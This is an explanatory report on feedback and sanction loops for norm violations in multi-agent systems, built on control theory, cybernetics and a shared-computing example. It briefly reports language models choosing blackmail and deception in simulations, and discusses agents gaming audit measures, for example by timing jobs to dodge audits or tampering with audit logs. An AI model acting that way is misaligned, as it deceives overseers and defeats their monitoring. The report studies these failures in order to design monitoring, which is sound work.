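# Feedback and sanction loops for correcting norm violations in multi-agent systems

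## What a correction loop is and how it applies to agents

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, or agents, that make their own decisions in a shared environment, such as bidders in an electronic marketplace, robots in a warehouse, or language-model assistants that use the same tools and computers. The agents often belong to different owners who want different things, so the system works only if they keep to some common standards. One way to hold them to those standards is a feedback and sanction loop, which monitors what the agents do, compares it with a stated norm, and penalises departures. The penalty is expected to bring behaviour back towards the norm. These loops draw on control engineering for the theory of error correction and on normative multi-agent systems research, a branch of computer science, for the theory of norms, violations and sanctions among software agents.

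### Negative feedback in a heated house

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, begins with a thermostat that controls a gas furnace. It is 50 °F outside and the occupants want the house at 65 °F. When the house is colder than that, the thermostat opens the gas valve, and the furnace supplies heat faster than the house loses it. When the temperature rises slightly above 65, the thermostat shuts the valve. The house then cools to slightly below 65 and the cycle repeats. This is negative feedback, in which a deviation triggers an action that opposes it.

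In the thermostat example, room temperature is the controlled variable, the measured quantity that the loop is meant to keep steady. The set point is 65 °F, and the tolerance band is the small range around it in which the thermostat changes nothing. The thermometer is the sensor, the logic that compares its reading with the set point is the controller, and the furnace is the actuator, the device that can change the controlled variable. The house is the process, and heat leaking out into the cold is the disturbance. Even when every part works, rooms can be uncomfortable if the sensor is in the wrong place. In one textbook author's home, new ovens stand against the other side of the wall that holds the thermostat, so baking dinner on a cold day warms the sensor and leaves the study freezing.

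Gain is how strongly the loop responds to a given deviation. The same chapter shows what it buys with a car in which one degree of throttle adds 10 mph and a 1% slope costs 5 mph. If the driver fixes the throttle for 65 mph, the car climbs that slope at 60. Now let a controller open the throttle by 10 degrees for every mph of shortfall. Writing r for the desired speed, y for the actual speed, u for the throttle angle and w for the slope in per cent:

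u = 10(r − y) and y = 10u − 5w, so y = (100r − 5w) / 101.

The slope now slows the car by about 0.05 mph, a hundredth of what it did before. But the car also runs about 0.6 mph too slow on level ground, because this controller pushes only while there is a shortfall, so some shortfall has to remain. Similarly, a sanction loop that applies pressure only in proportion to the violations it finds needs a few violations to maintain that pressure.

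More gain would shrink the error further, but too much makes the loop unstable, as when a public-address amplifier is turned up until it howls. Delay, the time between a deviation and the moment its correction takes effect, lowers the gain at which this happens, because a strong correction that arrives late can make the loop oscillate. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to another control textbook, lists two drawbacks of feedback that also matter for sanctions: it can cause instability, and it can carry sensor noise into the system. In a sanction loop the monitor is the sensor, so its mistakes turn into penalties.

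In positive feedback, which is not necessarily beneficial, a deviation produces more of the same. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopedia of cybernetics, gives the examples of compound interest, population explosions, and bankruptcy, where one loss leads to the next until everything stops. Norm violations can behave this way. If agents that overuse a shared service slow it down for the others, the others have more reason to overuse it too, and the sanction loop has to be strong enough to outweigh that incentive. A badly designed sanction can strengthen the incentive. For example, a fine may leave an agent so short of funds that it can cover its costs only by committing another violation.

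### Cybernetics and homeostasis

The practice of treating machines, bodies and societies as loops of this kind goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In *Cybernetics* (1948), he named the field after the Greek word for steersman and identified its first significant paper as James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 article on governors, the devices that hold a steam engine to a steady speed. Wiener compared a patient with a damaged cerebellum to a badly designed thermostat. The patient reaches for a cigarette, swings past it, swings back too far, and never gets hold of it, and the thermostat makes a house's temperature oscillate in much the same way.

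The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word *homeostasis* in 1926, according to IEEE's *Cybernetics*. It means keeping essential variables within bounds despite disturbances. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made the notion precise in *Design for a Brain* (1952), where an animal's essential variables are the closely linked ones on which its survival depends. Blood pressure is essential because a man soon dies if it drops by three quarters, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one does him no harm. Blood glucose has to stay between roughly 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. When it falls, adrenaline makes the liver release stored sugar and appetite grows. When it rises, insulin makes the liver take sugar back, and past the upper limit the kidneys excrete the surplus.

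Homeostasis is thus a good deal less demanding than rigidity. Nearly everything may vary, provided a few quantities stay inside their limits, and a designer of sanctions can take the same attitude: the aim is a tolerable level of violation, which does not require that every agent comply in every round. Ashby's other warning is that stability belongs to the whole loop and to none of its parts. Two systems that are each stable alone can form an unstable one when joined, so an accurate monitor and a reasonable fine do not guarantee a well-behaved combination. (Two further ideas of Ashby's matter later: requisite variety, the principle that a regulator needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances, and ultrastability, in which a system changes its own way of responding once essential variables leave their limits.)

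Wiener mostly doubted that societies regulate themselves as bodies do. He found an "extreme lack of efficient homeostatic processes" in the body politic and thought free markets had none. He made an exception for small, close-knit communities, where public opinion reaches an offender who has to go on living among the neighbours. In large societies, the powerful escape that pressure through wealth, privacy and anonymity. This was one man's observation, unsupported by measurements, but it fits the trouble that designers of agent systems have with members nobody can identify.

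### The same loop with agents in it

Here, a norm is a stated standard of behaviour that an agent can violate. A sanction is a consequence attached to a detected violation, such as a warning, a fine, lost reputation or suspension. Some researchers, including Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, also count rewards for compliance as sanctions.

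*Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* (Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, 2008) presents a programming language for norms and illustrates it with a small program that simulates a railway station. The program keeps a list of facts, such as whether a passenger is on the platform and holds a ticket. After each action, it updates the facts and applies "counts-as" rules, one of which makes being on the platform without a ticket count as a violation. It then applies sanction rules, one of which turns that violation into a fine of 10 euros. The program therefore includes monitoring, judgement and sanction, but it does not determine what the passenger does next. If the fine doesn't affect whether the passenger buys a ticket tomorrow, the chain of cause and effect stops at the fine and the passenger's behaviour has not been regulated.

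| Part of the loop | Heated house | Population of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled variable | Room temperature | Share of agents in violation |
| Set point | 65 °F | Share of violations aimed at |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Monitor that reads logs or audits agents |
| Controller | Comparison and switching logic | Judgement: is this a violation, and what should follow? |
| Actuator | Furnace | Sanction |
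| Process | House | The agents, who change their behaviour or do not |
| Disturbance | Cold weather | Newcomers, surges in demand, new ways round the norm |

A thermostat only compares a reading with a set point, but a sanction loop makes two comparisons. It compares each agent's act with the norm, which has no exact counterpart in home heating, and it compares the share of violators in the population with the share the designer will accept. A loop can classify individual acts very accurately and still leave the share of violators far from the accepted level.

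Designers of current systems for language-model agents divide the work in much the same way. In *Institutional AI* (2026), an "Oracle" checks public action logs and communication records against a manifest of forbidden actions, and a "Controller" imposes the sanctions. Neither needs access to an agent's inner workings, so one manifest can cover both simple rule-based programs and language models. "Controller" has a different meaning in the process model that Yan and colleagues describe. There, a Detector notices actions that fall under a norm, and an Evaluator, the role closest to the engineer's controller, judges them and picks the sanction. An Executor then applies the sanction, and a Controller checks afterwards whether it worked.

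### Preventing violations or answering them

An alternative to a correction loop is to make the forbidden action impossible, as a ticket gate does. Researchers call this regimentation. Enforcement leaves the violation possible but detects and sanctions it, as a ticket inspector does. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, in *Regulated MAS* (2013), credit the distinction in this field to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, and remark that a constraint nobody can break looks less like a norm than like a law of physics. Some systems use only regimentation. In their survey, *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013) note that agents can never violate the norms under ISLANDER, a tool for designing electronic institutions.

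Regimentation has the advantage that there are no violations to detect or fines to collect, but it is rarely available. Noriega and colleagues consider it viable only in totally controlled settings. A bank's software can block overdrafts, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Similarly, a marketplace cannot force a seller to ship the goods. In an open system, where agents from many owners enter and leave freely, much of what matters is outside the designer's control.

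A gate may be a poor idea even where it is feasible. Checking every passenger causes queues, so the simulated station does not check everyone on the platform. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) adds that it is sometimes better to let agents decide flexibly whether to comply. In one of Yan and colleagues' example rules, an agent that misses a deadline escapes the fine if it is in an emergency; with regimentation, someone would have to foresee every emergency. A designer can also use both methods. The station program fines passengers who stand on the platform without a ticket and blocks them from boarding the train, which it treats as the more serious offence. It seems right to reserve gates for the few violations that cannot be tolerated even once and to use sanctions for the rest.

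### Why agents are harder to regulate than a room

Unlike a furnace, which heats a room directly, a fine works only if the agent decides to behave differently, and the regulator does not control that decision. The same fine may deter one agent, have little effect on a second, and go unnoticed by a third whose software cannot represent fines.

Unlike a room controlled by a thermostat, agents also anticipate what the regulator will do. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) models agents who post content and gain more from bad posts than from good ones, while other agents earn a reward for each bad post they catch. The paper proves that no stable state in this model has perfect enforcement, although a designer can make violations as rare as desired. If monitoring were perfect, nobody would gain from a bad post, so nobody would submit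 one. The monitors would then stop checking, because checking takes effort and they are rewarded only for finding bad posts, and agents would again gain from posting bad content. The argument depends on rewarding monitors by results, so it does not apply to an authority that audits at a fixed rate regardless of what it finds.

An agent may also find it easier to change the measurement than its behaviour. The Pearson chapter describes a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. The supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the employee holding the thermometer under a cold tap. The textbook concludes that automatic control is sometimes better than manual control, but this is less reassuring when the process being controlled consists of people.

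Engineers can control a process whose characteristics drift if the drift is slow compared with the corrections. Wiener's example is a driver on an icy road who gives the steering wheel small, quick turns to feel how much grip there is, and steers accordingly. Agents that learn may not meet this condition, because each sanction may change how they respond to the next, and they may change as fast as the regulator can issue sanctions.

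Finally, agents can leave, and Alechina and colleagues point out that fines may be impossible to levy where an agent can rejoin under another identity. For this reason, Noriega and colleagues treat identification as a precondition for regulating agents. Wiener's villager had to move away for good to escape public opinion, but a software agent may return within a second with a new name and no record of its violations.

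### Two loops at two speeds

Everything so far belongs to the inner loop, which sanctions agents under fixed rules. The outer loop is slower and changes those rules, including what the norm requires, how large the penalties are, and how often anyone checks. In the house example, the thermostat runs the inner loop, and the people who decide that 65 °F is too cold run the outer one.

In Yan and colleagues' process model, a Legislator handles the outer task by reviewing the record of past sanctions and their outcomes, then updating norms and sanctions. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes a supervision framework in which one component monitors and sanctions, while the framework as a whole selects which norms to revise. The framework assumes a perfect monitor for each norm, which few real systems will have.

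The outer loop is needed because the inner loop sanctions violations whether the cause is disobedient agents or a bad norm. Noriega and colleagues suggest that widespread violation may call for stricter enforcement, but may equally show that the agents have found a better way of doing things. The inner loop also misses a norm that holds the whole system back if agents fully comply with it, because there are no violations to detect. The outer loop needs to run more slowly than the inner one. If the rules change before agents have responded to the old ones, nobody can tell which set of rules produced the behaviour.

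### A running example: the shared computing service

In a hypothetical system, two hundred agents share a computing service that runs in rounds. Each agent has a quota, and the norm is to stay within it. Only an audit reveals a job's true consumption, so the service cannot cut agents off at the limit.

- An agent that exceeds its quota gains 5 credits in that round, credits being the service's currency.
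- The service audits each agent with probability 0.2 per round.
- The hit rate is 0.9: of the violators it audits, the service flags 90%.
- The false alarm rate is 0.02: of the compliant agents it audits, the service wrongly flags 2%.

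## Choosing what to keep steady and writing the norm

The owner of the computing service sets quotas so that jobs finish on time, which they do as long as the total load stays within the machines' capacity. Suppose each quota is 10 units of computing per round, a typical violator uses 15, and the machines can carry 2,200. If all 200 agents use their full quotas, the load is 2,000. Each violator adds 5 units, so the machines reach capacity at 40 violators, or 20% of the population, and jobs queue if there are more.

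The share of agents in violation is a better controlled variable than total load, because sanctions can change it. Total load is easy to read from the machines' own meters, but a high reading does not identify anyone to sanction, and on a quiet night the load can look normal while half the agents violate the norm. The service cannot observe the share of violators directly, so it has to rely on the flags that its audits raise. Those flags can misrepresent the share of violators, and that share can itself be a poor proxy for late jobs.

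### How much violation to tolerate

A set point of zero would be a mistake. The service audits about 40 agents a round, and with a false alarm rate of 0.02, a fully obedient population would still produce 0.8 flags a round. A controller that aimed for no flags would keep tightening against agents that had done nothing wrong. A better set point for the owner is 5%, which is 10 agents, with the loop doing nothing between 2% and 8%. The upper limit is well below the 20% at which jobs queue, because corrections take time and violations may keep growing in the meantime.

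The band also has to be wide compared with the noise in the measurement. With 10 violators, a round of audits reaches on average 2 of them and 38 compliant agents, which gives 2 × 0.9 + 38 × 0.02 = 2.56 flags. With 16 violators, at the upper edge of the band, the average is about 3.6 flags. The owner can't reliably detect that difference in a single round, because chance alone moves the count by about 1.5. Over 25 rounds, the expected totals are 64 and 90, and chance moves them by roughly 8, so the owner can tell them apart. However, some of the data in that total is 25 rounds old.

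A tolerance can also be a budget. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, adapt one from the engineering of large websites: B = (1 − SLO) × N, where N is the number of decisions and SLO, the service-level objective, is the share that should go right. At 95%, two hundred agents over 100 rounds may commit 1,000 violations between them. Telukunta and colleagues would give agents more freedom while plenty of the budget remains and return decisions to human review as it runs down. A budget suits harms that add up, such as lost money. It suits the computing service less well, because 40 violators in each of 25 rounds would use up exactly 1,000 violations while keeping the machines at their limit throughout those rounds. The CASE budget also counts policy breaches and cost overruns in the same total, so fewer of one leaves room for more of the other.

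### Acts to make impossible

Some acts do not belong in a tolerance band. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, distinguish regulation that responds to an error from regulation that responds to its cause. They argue that regulation by error always leaves some residual variation. For example, a centre in a cow's brain generates heat only after the blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin also detect icy air, and the body warms up before the blood cools.

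A sanction loop responds to errors, since the fine comes after the violation. A known fine also influences agents before they act, but the owner learns that a fine is too small only when an agent breaks the norm. The service can tolerate learning this from an overrun, which takes only 5 of its 200 spare units. But regimentation is needed for deleting another owner's files, because no fine repairs the damage, and for editing the audit log, because that disables the sensor on which all later correction depends.

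Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in a survey for Villata's special issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), describe several ways to regiment a norm: build it into the agents' own decision-making, ignore the forbidden action, or undo its effects. A service that runs other people's agents can't use the first, but it can refuse any attempt to write to the audit log, and it can restore deleted files from a backup. It could not undo the leak of a password. Alechina, Dastani and Logan add that sanctions require observable violations, as speeding fines require a way to observe speed. An intolerable act that can't be observed therefore has to be prevented.

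### Writing a norm that a machine can apply

For everything else the designer needs a written norm, precise enough for a program to apply. The usual template comes from political science. Crawford and Ostrom (1995), in *A Grammar of Institutions*, broke such statements into five components. The attribute is the actor, the deontic is "must", "must not" or "may", the aim is the action, the condition is when or where the statement applies, and the "or else" is the consequence of a breach. Frantz and Siddiki (2020), in *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook*, add the object, which is whatever receives the action. Here is the quota rule in that form:

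| Component | Quota rule |
|---|---|
| Attribute | Every agent registered with the service |
| Deontic | must not |
| Aim | consume |
| Object | more than 10 units of computing |
| Condition | in any one round, counting all jobs under its account |
| Or else | the billing program must charge the agent F credits when an audit reports an overrun |

The first five rows forbid overruns, but the last row punishes reported overruns, and some reports concern agents who complied. A looser wording would hide this difference. The last row has to refer to reports because the billing program cannot check whether an agent actually overran.

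The rule also relies on definitions. Frantz and Siddiki put these in separate "constitutive" statements, which create or define the things that other statements regulate, much as the counts-as rules of the simulated railway station do. The service needs a constitutive statement for "agent". If it defines an agent as an account, an owner with five accounts has five quotas.

The grammar has limits as a programming aid because its makers designed it for people who analyse policy. *IG Parser* (2025), which describes software for encoding statements in the grammar, covers informal and spoken rules as well as legal texts. The phrase "a reasonable amount of computing" fits the object slot, but no program can check it. The grammar shows a drafter which parts of a statement are missing, but not whether the parts present are computable. The governance graph in *Institutional AI* specifies similar elements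 for language-model agents, including who can act, what is observable and which actions carry penalties.

### Why the loop stays open without "or else"

Ostrom (2005) reserves the word "rule" for statements that have an "or else" and calls those without one "norms". This report uses "norm" more broadly. One of her examples of a norm is a sign on an office microwave with a request to clean up but no stated consequence for leaving a mess. Workers have only their conscience and a guess about how colleagues will react to guide them.

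Ostrom represents conscience as a quantity δ, the internal cost of breaking a norm. Exceeding the quota then gains an agent 5 − δ credits, so the agent stays within it only if δ is greater than 5. Among people who grew up in a stable community, δ may well be that large. In a conventional program, δ is zero unless a programmer put it there, and the service did not write the agents. The audit's result then does not affect the agent's payoff, which control engineers call an open loop.

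Language models are a less clear case because their training may incline them to follow a stated norm even without sanctions, but it would be unwise to depend on this. *Institutional AI* cites simulations in which leading models chose blackmail and deception while acknowledging that they were violating policy.

Ostrom argues that adding "or else" to a norm counts only if people enforce it. A village that threatens to punish people who let their livestock trample the irrigation channels also needs somebody to watch the channels and somebody to impose the punishment. In her formal version, a fine enters the violator's payoff only when one player monitors and another sanctions.

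Frantz and Siddiki build this into the grammar by making the "or else" a complete second statement with its own actor. Organic farmers must comply with the regulations, or else their certifiers must revoke the certification, or else the US Department of Agriculture may revoke the certifier's accreditation. The quota rule could likewise add an operator who must repair a billing program that fails to charge. Every such chain ends with an actor who faces no "or else".

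The consequence for breaking a norm is easy to leave out when writing it. *Governance in Practice* (2026), a study of how open-source software projects document roles, condenses Crawford and Ostrom's grammar into four dimensions: scope, privileges, obligations, and criteria for promotion or demotion. These correspond to the grammar's first four components. Demotion can serve as a sanction, but the scheme has no separate place to record who must do what when a member breaks a rule. That is reasonable for comparing documents, but a sanction loop would need a fifth heading for this information.

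### When agents satisfy the measure

A complete norm can still fail because its observable is a proxy, which an agent can improve without fixing the underlying problem. Suppose audits count only jobs that start and finish within one round. An agent can then launch its heavy jobs just before a round ends, so that neither round's audit counts them. The agent passes its audits, but the machines still slow down.

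The clearest sign in the data is a mismatch between the measure and the outcome it is meant to track. If audits find a 5% violation rate, the load should not exceed about 2,050 units, so a meter reading of 2,300 means that at least 250 units come from something the audits do not count. If flags fall after the service introduces a fine but waiting times do not improve, that suggests agents have changed only what they show. A cluster of agents at 9.9 units is weaker evidence, because an honest agent with plenty of work would also stop just short of 10.

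A more decisive test changes the measure. *Institutional AI* describes the CoinRun experiment, in which researchers trained agents on a video game whose coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still cleared the obstacles competently and ran to the right-hand end. They had learned the wrong goal from a correct reward rather than cheating, but the difficulty for an observer is the same. As long as the coin stays at the end, no amount of data can distinguish an agent that pursues the coin from one that just goes right. The service can run a similar test by counting the straddling jobs in a few randomly chosen rounds, without announcing it or fining anyone, and seeing how many apparently compliant agents exceed 10 units.

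Using several observables at once gives limited protection against gaming. Telukunta and colleagues recommend combining noisy signals into a single estimate with a stated uncertainty, and widening human review when the uncertainty is high. This works for random noise, but agents that profit from looking good will push every signal they know about in the same direction, and the combined estimate will be wrong with a low stated uncertainty. It seems better to keep at least one measure, such as the load meter, out of sanction decisions, so that no agent gains by distorting it. If that measure and the combined estimate continue to disagree, that is a reason to rewrite the norm.

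### Ashby's law of requisite variety

After writing the norm, the designer has to decide how many different responses the loop needs. Ashby's law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), gives a lower bound. Variety is the number of distinct possibilities, or the logarithm of that number. In the table below, three disturbances push the load above its target, and the service has three sanctions. To keep the arithmetic simple, each sanction removes a fixed amount of load. Each entry is the final load minus the target, so a negative number means idle machines.

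| Disturbance | Warning (−50) | Fine (−100) | Suspension (−150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty software update (+50) | 0 | −50 | −100 |
| Overuse becomes more profitable (+100) | +50 | 0 | −50 |
| Newcomers ignore quotas (+150) | +100 | +50 | 0 |

A service that picks the right sanction for each disturbance always ends at zero. If it can only issue fines, it ends at −50, 0 or +50. If it can issue both warnings and fines, it can reach zero for two of the disturbances, but the newcomers still leave it 50 units above zero.

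The general argument turns on the columns. No column contains the same outcome twice, so a regulator that wants to hold one outcome has to switch columns with every row. Once it runs out of columns it has to reuse one, and a new outcome appears. With r disturbances and c responses there are therefore at least r/c outcomes. In logarithms, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term K for buffering, which absorbs disturbances passively:

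V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where E stands for the essential variables, D for the disturbances and R for the regulator.

A tolerance band has a similar effect. If the owner accepts a deviation of 50 units either way, the fine alone is enough for all three rows. Spare capacity and a wide band can therefore partly replace a varied set of sanctions, and they are often cheaper. However, the law gives only a minimum, because a service with three sanctions gains nothing from them if it cannot tell a faulty update from a greedy agent.

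### Must a good regulator be a model?

Conant and Ashby went further, claiming in their title that every good regulator must be a model of its system. In their proof, S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome that S and R jointly determine. The states occur with fixed probabilities, and the regulator assigns a probability to each response in each state. The best regulator minimizes the entropy of Z, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are.

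All the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. If they sometimes led to z₁ and sometimes to z₂, shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the distribution more uneven and so lower its entropy, which means the regulator was not optimal. The regulator can therefore drop all but one of its responses in each state without changing the outcome. This leaves a mapping from S to R, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

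In the table above, that "model" is a three-line list: warn after a faulty update, fine when overuse becomes more profitable, suspend the newcomers. It contains nothing about why agents overrun or what they will do next. This is the main complaint of johnswentworth (2023) in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, which calls the claim "simply false" if making a model has its usual meaning of reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about them. On this reading, Conant and Ashby proved only that an optimal regulator without needless noise behaves *as if* it first worked out the system's state and then chose a response, though it need not do so internally.

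Conant and Ashby themselves allow that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call those unnecessarily complex. The proof does not cover regulators that are merely good enough, which include every sanction loop anyone is likely to build. It also does not address whether the outcome is good. Entropy measures only how much the outcome varies, so a service that is always 100 units over its target has an entropy of zero.

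Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, also note practical counterexamples, since artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They keep a version of the idea in which the model is part of an observer's interpretation of a successful regulator. This version does not require a designer to build a model.

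So the theorem supports matching responses to causes, but it does not require the owner of the computing service to simulate two hundred agents before fining any of them. Conant and Ashby also note that if the probabilities of the states change, the best mapping changes with them, so a list of sanctions fitted to last year's agents may be wrong for this year's.

### An inequality for human oversight

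Telukunta and colleagues try to turn requisite variety into a test that a company can pass or fail. Their concern is people who supervise fleets of AI agents, and the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 14 requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. They propose

V_human × G ≥ V_agents

where G is the gain from tools such as automatic triage, summaries and tiered escalation. The condition has to hold at peak variety, and they would block deployment wherever it fails. They also describe a "zero-touch deployment paradox": the easier it becomes to launch agents, the faster the right-hand side grows, so a company that automates deployment without raising G drifts towards failure. As a warning this is plausible. Whether it is a test depends on whether anyone can put numbers into it.

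The paper also states the condition in terms of entropy:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O)

Here H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour, H(O) is the variety of the oversight system, and H(A | O) is the uncertainty about the agents that remains once the state of the oversight system is known. As printed, the condition always holds, because the right-hand side is the mutual information between A and O, which equals H(O) − H(O | A) and so cannot exceed H(O). Even a supervisor who never does anything satisfies it, since H(O) and the right-hand side are then both 0.

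The first inequality can fail, but whether it does depends on choices the paper leaves open. If each agent in one round of the computing service independently violates its quota with probability 0.05, the full pattern of who complied has an entropy of about 57 bits, while the number of violators has an entropy of under 4 bits. A supervisor who reviews 20 cases a round and chooses one of four responses to each has at most 40 bits. Oversight therefore fails if the supervisor needs the full pattern and passes easily if the supervisor needs only the number of violators. Even for the full pattern, the required gain is about 1.4 if variety is measured in bits and about 160,000 if it is measured as the number of possibilities, and Ashby's law permits either convention.

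Correlation causes a worse problem. Suppose all two hundred agents run on the same model and fail together, so that in 5% of rounds every one of them violates its quota. The expected number of violations has not changed, but the entropy has fallen from 57 bits to about 0.3. By this measure the fleet is far easier to oversee, although it now overloads the machines in about one round in twenty. Telukunta and colleagues warn against this kind of shared failure elsewhere in the paper, but it would count as an improvement under their inequality.

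They admit that H(A) is hard to estimate precisely in production. In their assessment form, they ask companies for "variety budget calculations", but their worked example contains none. Their empirical studies don't fill this gap, because they didn't measure variety. They used language models to code 62 publicly documented failures of AI agents, with the first author settling disagreements, and found at least one weakness in human supervision in 69% of them, which is some evidence that oversight matters. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls the use of the law on human institutions "more art than science", and this work suggests that is still true.

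Two simpler checks do produce results. The first is to list the known disturbances and confirm that each has a response that works, as in the table of sanctions. The second is to compare workload with capacity. At the set point, the computing service raises 2.56 flags a round, so a reviewer who can examine three a round keeps up on average. If violations jump to 20%, flags rise to nearly 8 a round, and the backlog grows by about five cases a round until somebody adds reviewers or violations subside.

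## Detecting violations

So far, this report has described the computing service's audits only by their hit rate and false alarm rate. Both rates depend largely on what data an audit examines, who supplies that data, and how the auditor decides from it whether a violation occurred.

### What to watch, and whom to believe

A monitor can record actions, outcomes, messages between agents, or the ratings that agents give one another. Outcomes are often the easiest to record, but they can hide violations. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that refunds the correct amount without first checking that the customer is eligible. The customer receives the same reply and refund as they would from an agent that followed the procedure, so only the record of actions reveals the violation.

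Messages and ratings have a different weakness, in that their author may gain from the verdict. In *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, Modgil, Oren and colleagues describe a purchase in which a finance department must pay a supplier. If a message announcing the payment counts as payment, the department can send the message and keep the money. If the supplier's own report counts, the supplier can stay silent about money it has received and get the department fined. They propose that both sides agree beforehand on what evidence settles the question and on a trusted observer, such as a bank, to report it.

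Observation also costs money. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) gives the example of a smart home where nobody may raise the thermostat, lower it, or open a window while the air conditioning is on. A window sensor costs 1, a sensor for the air conditioning and thermostat costs 5, and the budget is 5. The window sensor is nearly useless alone because it can't detect whether the air conditioning is on. The other sensor detects all tampering with the thermostat but uses up the budget, so the window rule goes unenforced. Criado's algorithm chooses sensors by their cost and what they help to detect. In simulations, it did slightly worse than exhaustive search, which finds the best choice but would take too long in large systems.

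Checking only a sample of agents is another way to reduce the work of auditing. The computing service audits a fifth of its agents each round, so a persistent violator has a 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% chance of being flagged in any round and is first flagged after 5.6 rounds on average. Auditing everyone would shorten that to 1.1 rounds but require five times as many audits. The share of flags that are correct would stay the same, because correct and mistaken flags would both increase fivefold.

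### From observations to a verdict

In Modgil and colleagues' design, observers report facts, a monitor compares those facts with the norms, and a manager imposes sanctions. The monitor stores each norm as a diagram with five states: abstract (the norm currently applies to nobody), activated, violated, not violated, and expired. The observers' reports move the norm between states.

For the quota rule, the norm becomes active for an agent when a round starts. Its state is "not violated" while the agent's consumption is at most 10 units and changes to "violated" if consumption exceeds 10. The norm expires when the round ends, and the verdict is its state just before it expired.

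The framework tests for violation before expiry because a single event can both violate an obligation and end it. In one of the framework's examples, a traffic warden who finds an illegally parked car must post a penalty notice or call a tow truck before leaving. Leaving ends the obligation, and also violates it if the warden has done neither. A monitor that processed the expiry first would record the duty as fulfilled. The computing service must also test for violation first when a job's consumption reaches the log at the instant the round ends.

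Some norms can switch back and forth between violated and satisfied. A driver who must keep left is in violation while on the right and compliant again after moving over, whereas an agent that breaks a usage limit by using 11 units stays in violation. In either case, the diagram records which reported fact caused each change, which gives an accused agent a rudimentary explanation and something specific to dispute.

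### When the monitor cannot tell

The framework assumes that the observers can report every fact the norm refers to. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) drops that assumption and lets a monitor return "undefined" as well as "true" or "false". In its example, the speed limit on a stretch of road is 60 mph, cars travel at 60, 70 or 80, and the only camera detects only whether a car is exceeding 70. A car at 80 is certainly in violation, but cars at 60 and 70 produce the same reading, so the monitor returns "undefined" for both.

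They solve this by replacing the norm with one that the camera can apply without error, in this case a ban on exceeding 70. The car at 80 is still fined, the car at 70 escapes a fine, and the car at 60 is not at risk of one.

The general method rewrites each part of a norm using only the yes-or-no questions that the monitor can answer, and resolves every doubt in the agent's favour. A rewritten prohibition covers only cases that are certainly forbidden, takes effect only when its activation conditions certainly hold, and ends as soon as its ending conditions might hold. A rewritten obligation takes effect only when its activation conditions certainly hold, counts as fulfilled if the agent might have fulfilled it, and reaches its deadline only when the original deadline has certainly been reached. Every violation of the new norm is then also a violation of the old one. Alechina, Dastani and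 Logan prove that no other norm with this property would miss fewer violations if it were written in terms of the same questions. The computation can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

The new norm can still defeat the purpose of the old one. Suppose the service's meters reported only whether an agent had used more than 12 units. The approximated quota would be 12, and if all 200 agents learned this and each used all 12 units, the load would reach 2,400 on machines that carry 2,200, with no violations recorded. The method also assumes that readings are accurate, though coarse, so it does not protect against random errors such as those behind the service's 2% false-alarm rate.

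The alternative is to give the monitor the facts it lacks. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) study actions by language-model agents that look proper but break company policy because of facts outside the agent's visible context, such as an attribute of a person or file, or an earlier event in the session. Their enforcement system, Sentinel, keeps a graph of the organisation, simulates each proposed action on it, and checks the result against fixed rules. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification. Sentinel reached 93.0% accuracy on their benchmark, though some types of violation remained difficult.

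### Paying agents to watch one another

When central monitoring takes too many resources, the agents can monitor one another if they have an incentive to. In the content-posting system of Alechina and colleagues, agents earn tokens by catching bad posts. They need a token to post, and tokens have no other use.

Take inadvertent violations first. An agent gains nothing from a bad post and does not know that it is bad. If a share b = 0.2 of all posts are bad, each round works like this:

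1. A randomly chosen agent wants to post and pays one token to another random agent.
2. Every agent with fewer than k tokens volunteers to check the post, and the system picks one volunteer at random.
3. If the post is good, it appears, and the checker earns nothing.
4. If the post is bad, the system discards it, and the checker receives 1/b = 5 tokens from a random agent that has at least 5.

A checker finds a bad post one time in five and earns five tokens for it, so a check earns one token on average, which is the price of posting. A randomly chosen agent pays the reward, which keeps the total number of tokens constant. If a central bank paid it, a lucky run for the checkers would create too many tokens, and agents with plenty of tokens do not volunteer to check. An unlucky run would leave agents unable to post. The violator could pay instead, but as Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018)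 point out in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, every agent would then need six tokens before it could post, one for the post and five to cover the possible reward. Since the violations are accidents, each agent pays the same on average either way.

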